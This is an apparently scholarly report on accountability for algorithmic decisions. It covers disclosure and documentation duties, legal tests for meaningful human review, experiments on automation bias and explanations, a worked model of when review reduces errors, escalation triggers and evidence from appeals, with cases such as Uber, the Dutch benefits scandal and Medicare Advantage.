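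The October draft required deployers to name the sources of personal data, including data brokers, courts and former employers, and presumed that they knew where their vendors got information. Crenshaw called this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and asked for broad categories instead. Tracing every source would be expensive, but an applicant can't correct a mistake at a data broker whose name she doesn't know, and a deployer that can't find out where its inputs come from can't check them for errors.

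The draft also treated a person's score as personal data that she could ask to see. The Chamber feared that people would use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. One applicant learns little about a model from one score, but a broker who collected thousands of scores and files could build a fair imitation of it. The objection is therefore much stronger against bulk requests than against a refused applicant's request for her own score.

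Consumer groups thought the draft rules required too little. In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, unrelated to the hospital-software company Epic), the Consumer Federation of America and the child-safety group Fairplay called the rules a positive step but said deployers could use several provisions to avoid responsibility.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, with the example of a job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information", which she can do nothing with. If she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience against a minimum of twelve, she can question the record, how the employer applied the minimum, or the conclusion it drew. Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a system's output from the organisation's reasons for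 acting on it. The applicant in the log example could accept that high card use produced much of her 14% and still dispute the bank's 10% threshold.

### Whether organisations keep and publish the records

New York City offers the best evidence on disclosure duties because its hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, has been in force since 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

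The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer with no published audit may use no tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". Colorado's presumption about reviewed scores makes it harder for an employer to conclude that its tool is exempt, but the employer still makes the first judgement.

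Enforcement in New York was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Candidates often can't see these tools, so waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

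Governments have had trouble keeping complete and accurate records of their own algorithmic tools. The British government requires its central departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register contained only 33 records that January, about a year after the government announced that publication would be mandatory. The register has grown since, but the number of records doesn't show what share of the tools the register covers. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office checked 20 federal agencies' AI inventories in 2023 against the instructions for compiling them and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

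Voluntary documentation tends to omit the information a deployer most needs. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. A hospital or bank choosing a model from such a site would often learn how the developer built it but not where it fails. Many of those models are experiments that nobody uses for serious decisions, so commercial products may be better documented.

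The largest AI companies do not necessarily disclose more. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models and business. Their average score was 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025, though the researchers changed both the questions and the companies assessed, so the fall exaggerates any real decline. A bank that builds a loan assistant on one of these models still has to complete its own documentation, even though the supplier's has large gaps.

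There is much less evidence that documentation improves decisions. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models and saw downloads rise moderately. This shows that people noticed the cards or found the models more easily, but not whether they chose better models. Boyd (2021) tested the question more directly in a small study, *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. She gave engineers a dataset with known problems and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Those who also received a datasheet, a structured description of the data's origin and contents, were more likely to notice the problems. A researcher could test whether a log or a refusal letter has the same effect by planting errors in loan files and comparing how many of the errors applicants and investigators find with different versions of the record.

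## Human review of individual recommendations

We can't tell from the loan log above whether officer 17 would have noticed if the model had been wrong. Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. Several laws treat such review as a safeguard, and some exempt decisions that have it from stricter rules, so organisations have a reason to claim they provide it. But findings on how many errors reviewers catch vary widely.

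### What the law counts as review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. It doesn't define "solely", so regulators have had to work out how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. In a 2019 summary of the European position, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data-protection regulator, said reviewers should weigh the recommendation, should not "routinely" apply it, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the regulator also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers keep agreeing with the system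 and can't show that they assessed its outputs.

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that this changed the rule on solely automated decisions from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a permission with safeguards. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The regulator's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the reviewer should review the decision at a point where this can affect the result, be able to influence the result, have the authority to change it, have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, and occasional spot checks are not enough because all five conditions apply to every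 decision. The review has to come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it.

This guidance appears to still be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the regulator, by then renamed the Information Commission, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs correctly, disregard or reverse those outputs, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny to catch its errors. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For uses on the sensitive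 list, these duties start in December 2027.

California's rules on automated decisions don't apply to a system that does not replace human decision-making. To qualify for this exemption, the business must have a person who knows how to interpret and use the system's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

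Under Colorado's law, due to start in January 2027, coverage depends on how much the output influenced the decision. The presumption about reviewed scores comes from the attorney general's rules, not the law itself. Before he adopted them, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two draft standards. Both would presume that a score mattered if it reached the decision-maker before or during the decision and agreed with the outcome, but they differed in the evidence that could rebut this. Under the first, an employer could show that the manager recorded an independent judgment before the score was available, never looked at the score, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade. Under the second, the employer could show that a manager with the necessary authority and understanding had independently reviewed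 substantial other information that supported the outcome. The second is close to California's test because careful review could take the decision outside the law. Under the first, the law would still cover a decision if the manager read the score carefully and gave it some weight.

| Rule | What it looks at | Effect of real review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | whether a person with authority and competence influenced the decision | the limits on solely automated decisions do not apply |
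| UK, Articles 22A–22D | meaningful involvement in each decision | the safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply |
| AI Act, Article 14 | whether overseers can understand, disregard and stop the system | none, because the duty applies anyway |
| California | interpretation, analysis and authority | the rules on automated decisions do not apply |
| Colorado | whether the output was more than a trivial factor | none by itself, unless the deployer rebuts the presumption |

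Employers can easily misjudge their own position under these tests. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a recruitment study published with the draft guidance, reports that most employers the regulator asked thought automated scores only supported their managers' decisions. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can see everyone's answers. She reads the green candidates' files carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so the people who most need a real review don't get one. In the regulator's view, the red candidates received solely automated decisions, even though she clicked the button to reject them. European regulators have chosen AI in recruitment for their 2027 joint enforcement action, according to *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the French regulator, CNIL.

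UK employers that admit their rejections are automatic can now usually continue the practice, provided they tell candidates and let them challenge the result. Under the old rule, the same admission could have meant that the practice was unlawful, which gave employers a reason to add a token human reviewer.

### Uber's blocked drivers

The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far over missing review, for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about it. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published in October 2026 by the EDPB, the board that brings the EU's data-protection regulators together, reports that Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently blocked them if low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their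 Uber income while blocked. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The board's summary doesn't give Uber's grounds of appeal, but the company had defended similar decisions before. When drivers accused of fraud sued it in Amsterdam, Uber argued that employees in a specialist risk team had decided to deactivate their accounts. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2023, finding that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic. Both courts examined the same team and procedure, so a deployer can't assume that involving staff will satisfy a judge, and it needs evidence of what they did in each case.

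### Dutch benefit officials who were not told why

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications staff should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores by hand but received no information about why the model had scored them so highly. One factor in the scores was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection authority later found the processing unlawful and discriminatory.

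These officials could examine a file and reach their own conclusion, but they did not know why a family had been marked as suspicious. A loan officer who learns that card use drove a score can check the card balance. Without a reason like that, the officials had to search the whole file for something wrong, and at that time a missing signature could be enough to start a demand for repayment. They also could not object to the use of nationality, because the screen did not show that it had been used.

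In the wider benefits scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, the state wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. The model was only one cause. Officials also demanded that parents repay the full benefit after small mistakes, and some of the worst fraud investigations didn't depend on the model. A reviewer who understood the scores would still have applied the repayment rules.

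### When review adds errors

Reviewers can be wrong too. Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones but overturn 3% of the right ones.

| | Recommendations | Overturned by reviewers | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Right | 9,500 | 285 | 285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 485 | 585 |

Review has raised the number of errors from 500 to 585 because the false-alarm rate, though only 3%, applies to 19 times as many cases as the catch rate.

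To find out when review helps, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right recommendations that they overturn. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

In the example, the left side is 0.40 / 0.03, about 13, and the right side is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Review would help if reviewers caught more than 57% of the errors, if they wrongly overturned fewer than 2.1% of the correct recommendations, or if the model were wrong more than 7% of the time.

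The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. With a model that is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewers would correct 80 of 200 errors but introduce 294 new ones, more than doubling the total. Reviewers who reduced errors with an older model can therefore increase them with a more accurate one, even if their own performance hasn't changed.

The formula counts all errors equally, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. Review still does more good than harm here if each error that reviewers correct is at least 1.43 times as harmful as each one they introduce (285 / 200). That could well be true of benefit checks, where a wrong suspicion may leave a family without rent money and a missed overpayment costs the state a modest sum. The formula also works only if overturning a wrong recommendation produces a right decision. This is true of a yes-or-no loan decision, but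 a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The tasks varied a great deal and many participants were not professionals, so the average is weak evidence about any particular workplace. It is still a good reason to measure *c* and *f* before relying on reviewers.

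### Experiments in which people followed bad advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct a racially biased hiring tool. The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates for a job, with four minutes to read the résumés. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to favour one group by choosing two people from it and one from the other. The participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or completely biased.

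The analysis covers 1,526 of these choices. For well-paid jobs, the table gives the chance that a participant picked two white candidates rather than one.

| Recommendations | Chance of favouring white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% |
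| Only non-white candidates recommended | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked the same kind of résumé. At that level, participants reproduced the tool's preferences almost exactly. They resisted its preferences a little only when the bias was total. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still often followed them.

The participants had little time and no job to fill. Because the candidates were equally qualified, following the tool did not lower the quality of their selections, and in any single choice it was a reasonable way to break a tie. The discrimination is visible only across many choices, which no individual reviewer sees. A deployer that relies on case-by-case review to prevent this kind of bias is therefore expecting reviewers to detect a pattern from a single case.

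In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair, and they followed both equally often. Those advised by the fair AI made choices that were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override the AI. Staff who don't know whether overriding is part of their job will probably do it rarely.

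Experience helps reviewers catch wrong recommendations, but they still miss some. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
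| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The gap overstates the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions will have raised the figures in the first column. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images that came with incorrect suggestions.

### Where reviewers resisted or corrected the system

Other experts were misled much less often. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but they dropped a correct first estimate for the AI's wrong one 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

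The admissions experiment described earlier also found little deference. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, and Lee and colleagues estimated that showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a rise of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out heavy reliance on the score but not a modest effect. Because it relies on disagreements between the two models, it can't show whether officers would notice an error that both models made.

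Lee and colleagues also review evidence from offices where staff had used a score for years. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When the system displayed wrong scores, the workers were less likely to follow them, even though departing from a score required a supervisor's approval. Another study of the county found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children, and that the workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%. In Kentucky, however, judges in bail cases overrode a lenient default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the disparity.

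Differences between these settings probably explain much of the spread. The call workers in Allegheny could hear the caller and look up a family's records, and the admissions officers had essays and letters, so both had evidence that the model lacked. Wilson's participants had only the recommendation and résumés designed to be equal. The pathologists formed an opinion before they saw the AI's. Knowledge of AI may also matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

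The judges in Kentucky were not deferring to the recommendations, so the results there need a different explanation. Reviewers who are free to override recommendations bring their prejudices as well as their knowledge to the decision, and a deployer can find out which has more influence only by comparing overrides across groups.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

An explanation ought to help if the Dutch officials' problem was that they didn't know why the model had flagged a family. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure from short case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a normal model and some from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia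 in older patients. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the image regions that had influenced the model.

| | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

When the model was biased, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant regions, such as bone, so a careful reader had a chance to notice. The clinicians recovered only about two of the eleven points they had lost, and that gain could be due to chance.

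Explanations can also make people defer more. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI about as accurate as they were for tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school entrance questions. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, apparently because people took them as a sign of competence.

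The content of an explanation also affects which recommendations people override. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people guess occupations from short biographies with an AI's help, and highlighted the words that had supposedly driven its answer. People overrode more of the answers that matched stereotypes when the highlighted words were plainly about gender, but went along with stereotyped mistakes when the words looked relevant to the job. The highlighting did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones in either case. This is a serious problem for a loan officer, because an explanation may list only relevant-looking factors such as income and debt, even if the applicant's postcode affected the recommendation.

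*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check than to work out. People didn't bother to check when it took as much effort as solving the maze. This fits the other results fairly well. A doctor can't quickly verify a heat map on an X-ray, but a loan officer who sees "card use at 92%" can look up the balance in a minute. A useful explanation therefore points reviewers to something they can check against another source.

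### Arranging the review so that people catch errors

The most direct way to stop a recommendation from shaping a reviewer's judgement is to withhold it at first. A loan officer, for example, reads the file, records a provisional decision, then sees the model's score and makes a final decision. In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues (2024), participants judged fictional defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that making people decide first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation, but participants liked these versions least.

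Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this design with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, even when it was right, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In the formula, deciding first may raise both *c* and *f*. It also takes longer, and it isn't feasible when a tool has reduced 5,000 job applications to a ranked list of 20. Where it is feasible, the deployer can see from the record how often the score changed the officer's mind and, later, whether the score or the officer was right. Under the first of Colorado's proposed standards, the record could also be evidence that the score didn't influence the decision.

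Planted errors also counter people's tendency to stop looking for things they rarely find. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched images for tools among other objects, and missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose model is wrong once in a hundred cases is in a similar position. Airport scanners therefore occasionally add false weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A bank could similarly plant loan files altered so that the recommendation is clearly wrong, and withdraw them before any letter goes out. If officers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate for such errors is probably between 30% and 50%. Their rate for real errors may be lower, because real errors can be subtler than invented ones. The bank should tell officers that planted files exist, but not which ones they are.

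The time reviewers have for each case is easier to check, and organisations have sometimes allowed almost none. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had turned down more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a computer system flagged a mismatch between the test and the diagnosis. Cigna disputed the account. As far as is known, the system wasn't a learned model, but no doctor can weigh a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Organisations can calculate the review time they need before launch. If a proper look at a loan file takes six minutes, 10,000 recommendations need 1,000 hours of work. If a bank has budgeted for only 200 hours, most of the reviews will be nominal.

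The evidence for training is weaker than its place in laws and policies suggests. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), reviewing decades of research on pilots and machine operators, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Practice with real failures does seem to help. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the automated adviser make mistakes during training checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. In a study of something closer to ordinary workplace bias training, Wilson and colleagues found that participants who took a test of their unconscious associations before the hiring task were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job. None of the individual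 comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is at best a reason for further research.

Many organisations judge their reviewers by the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff depart from. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The log is valuable, but the rate alone can be badly misleading. In the worked example, reviewers overturned 485 of 10,000 recommendations, or 4.85%. The model was wrong 5% of the time, so a manager comparing the two figures would think the reviewers were doing almost perfectly. Yet only 41% of their overrides were right, and 300 errors got through. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking its recommendations.

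A target for overrides would make things worse, because staff can meet it by overturning cases at random. It is better to estimate *c* and *f* separately, using planted errors for *c* and an independent second review of a sample of overrides for *f*. Because of selective labels, only overrides that led to a loan can be checked against repayment records.

Reviewers sometimes override a score for reasons other than doubting its prediction. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth does predict reoffending, so any comparison with rearrests would count these overrides as errors. But many people think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and the score couldn't reflect that. A deployer that records the reasons for overrides can distinguish such cases from disagreements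 about the facts.

### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe or encourage it. His empirical claim is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they struggle to judge the quality of a recommendation and often override the wrong ones. He also argues that if a law assumes a human will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a faulty or contested system and point to the human as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker, although the agency bought the system and the vendor built it.

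The Dutch case and the British recruitment findings both fit this argument closely. The Dutch officials' review made the selection of families look like ordinary casework but didn't remove the discrimination. In the British findings, most employers thought the scores only supported their managers' decisions, although the managers often seemed to skip the lower-scoring candidates.

Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. None of the legal tests in the table above requires this much, because a reviewer can satisfy them by having the right information and powers, even if nobody measures how many errors she catches.

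One could reply that the first step is too general, because the call workers in Allegheny did correct bad scores and a law that removed them would have let more mistakes through. Green can accept this, since his proposal allows human oversight wherever an agency has evidence for it. The remaining disagreement is about the default when there is no evidence yet. If an agency would use a system with or without reviewers, a weak check may be better than none, provided it meets the condition derived above. Green's position is stronger when the agency could adopt the system only because reviewers made it acceptable.

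Reviewers can do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as treating people with dignity, giving reasons, slowing a process down and being answerable for the result. An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear her out even if that person is no more accurate than the model. These roles need different arrangements. Someone whose job is to listen has to meet the applicant, and someone who is answerable for a decision needs the power to refuse the recommendation without being penalised. An officer with six minutes and a score on his screen is unlikely to fill any of these roles, and a law that asks only for "human oversight" doesn't specify which of them the organisation should provide.

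## Escalation, appeals and the power to stop a system

Escalation means passing a case, or a doubt about the whole system, to someone with more information or authority. Reviewers need it because they can do little about a case they aren't qualified to judge, and even less about a fault that affects thousands of cases they never see. An organisation needs separate procedures for cases that need a closer look before it acts, for people who object afterwards, and for employees who think the system is faulty.

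| | A case before action | An appeal after the decision | A doubt about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | low confidence, an unusual input or a severe outcome | the affected person objects | an employee notices a pattern, such as refusals based on old addresses |
| Who receives it | a specialist or senior reviewer | someone who took no part in the decision | a named person outside the team that built or bought the system |
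| What they can see | the full file and the recommendation | the log, the reasons given and any new evidence | logs, overrides and test results across all cases |
| What they can change | the decision | the decision, and the record behind it | how the organisation uses the system, or whether it does |
| Deadline | before the decision takes effect | a legal or published limit, often some weeks | a first answer within days, or at once if people are coming to harm |
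| How the outcome gets back to the model's maintainers | the corrected decision, with the cause of the error | the same, plus a search for other people with the same problem | a written decision, which also goes to the employee |

The last row is easy to neglect. If an appeals officer corrects one old address and closes the file, the maintainers never learn that the model is using old addresses, and everyone else whose address is out of date has to appeal too.

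### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Organisations often use the model's confidence to decide which cases to escalate to staff. In selective prediction, the model handles cases where its confidence is above a set limit, and staff handle the rest. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), also takes account of how well staff decide. The software trains on past cases and the decisions staff made on them, and learns to refer cases to staff when they are likely to do better than the model. It may leave a low-confidence case to the model if staff usually get such cases wrong.

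Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a system of this kind on past British breast-screening data. Compared with the usual procedure, in which two readers examine each X-ray, it produced 25% fewer false positives and missed no more cancers, while cutting clinicians' workload by 66%. The test couldn't show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the difficult images.

The confidence limit should depend on what reviews and errors cost. Suppose a model proposes decisions on 2,000 benefit claims a day and estimates the probability *p* that each proposal is wrong. A review costs £20, a wrong decision costs £1,000, and reviewers correct 60% of the wrong proposals they see. Reviewing a claim then saves 0.6 × £1,000 × *p*, or £600*p*, on average. That is more than the £20 it costs if

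*p* > 20/600 ≈ 3.3%.

This ignores correct proposals that reviewers wrongly overturn. If they overturned 1% of these, also at £1,000 each, the limit would rise to 4.9%.

If 15% of the claims are above 3.3%, reviewers receive 300 a day. At 12 minutes per claim, reviewing them takes 60 hours, or eight people working seven and a half hours each.

### Four reviewers instead of eight

Now suppose the agency employs only four reviewers. Of the 300 proposals, 30 are wrong, and 24 of those are among the 150 that the model ranks as riskiest. They could carefully read either those 150 or the first 150 to arrive, or they could spend six minutes on each of the 300. The table uses an assumed detection rate of 25% for the faster reading, instead of 60%.

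| Arrangement | Errors corrected per day | Saving after the cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reviewers, all 300 claims | 18 | £12,000 |
| Four reviewers, the riskiest 150 | 14.4 | £11,400 |
| Four reviewers, the first 150 to arrive | 9 | £6,000 |
| Four reviewers, all 300 at double speed | 7.5 | £4,500 |

Four reviewers can achieve most of the benefit if they start with the riskiest claims, but the agency then has to admit that nobody reads the other 150. Reviewing at double speed gives the worst result, though the records look best because every claim has a reviewer's name on it.

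If the agency insists on 12 minutes for each of the 300 claims, the queue grows by 150 claims a day. After 20 working days it contains 3,000, and a new claimant waits 20 working days for a decision. An agency should therefore decide in advance what happens to claims that nobody has time to read.

### Errors the model is sure about

All of this depends on the model's estimates of its own errors. If it estimates a 2% chance of error on claims it gets wrong 6% of the time, none of them goes to a reviewer, though reviewing each one would save £16 on average after costs. Estimates that are accurate overall can still be too low for a particular group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2021) found that letting a model abstain on uncertain cases could widen accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining cases even fell, because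 the model was confident in its wrong answers.

A model's confidence score applies only to the label it was trained to predict. The American health-cost model could have predicted a patient's future spending with high confidence and still have underestimated how ill she was. A shortcut can also make a model more confident, because a hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray is much easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung.

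Some triggers don't rely on the model's confidence.

| Trigger | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | an income higher than any in the training data | an ordinary-looking claim can also be wrong |
| Conflict with a simple rule | the model refuses a claim that a short checklist would grant | the rule may be the one that is wrong |
| Severe outcome | the decision would end a family's only income | there may be too many such cases to review |
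| Random sample | 2% of the claims that nothing else selected | rare faults take a long time to appear |

The same formula supports a severity trigger. If a wrong decision costs £20,000 instead of £1,000, review is worthwhile whenever the probability of error exceeds 0.17%, and few models can estimate such small probabilities reliably.

A random sample is the only trigger here that can reveal errors nobody thought of. Checking 2% of the other 1,700 claims means reading 34 a day, which is almost a full day's work for one more person. After 20 days the agency has 680 results. If 34 of those claims were wrong, the error rate among claims the model rated safe is probably between 3.4% and 6.6%. The whole range is above the 3.3% limit, so the agency should stop trusting the model's estimates. The sampled claims need a slower reading than usual, because reviewers who miss 40% of errors would make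 the model look more accurate than it is.

### What appeals reveal about first decisions

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people, lets private insurers run plans known as Medicare Advantage. The insurers require doctors to get approval before providing some expensive care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in whole or in part in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. The data don't show which decisions involved a model, or how many of the refusals that nobody appealed would also have been reversed.

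The share of appeals that succeed can be much higher than the share of refusals that were wrong, because people with a strong case may be more likely to appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 150 of them wrongly. People appeal 100 of the wrong refusals and 25 of the right ones, and the insurer judges every appeal correctly. It reverses 100 of the 125 refusals appealed, or 80%, although only 15% of all its refusals were wrong.

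The real figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8% of refusals. Successful appeals made up 9.3% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807), which is the error rate if every unappealed refusal was right. Nobody appealed 88.5% of refusals, and counting all of those as errors too gives the upper figure. Even the lower figure may be too high, because it counts every reversal as an error, and KFF points out that the original request may simply have lacked a document. Appeals also don't reveal care that an insurer wrongly approved, because nobody appeals an approval.

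In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on care after a hospital stay, covering 19 insurers in June 2024. The refusal rates in the table come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, and the overturn rates come from ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* and PALTmed (2026).

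| Request for a stay in | Refused | Overturned, of those appealed |
|---|---|---|
| a long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% |
| an inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 43% |
| a skilled nursing facility | 12% | 95% |

The overturn rate was highest for the kind of care that insurers refused least. Insurers may have been wrong most often about that care, but the people who appealed may also have differed between the three kinds of care. Patients and providers appealed only 18% of the nursing-facility refusals. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially missed out on necessary care. According to the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general was also concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed.

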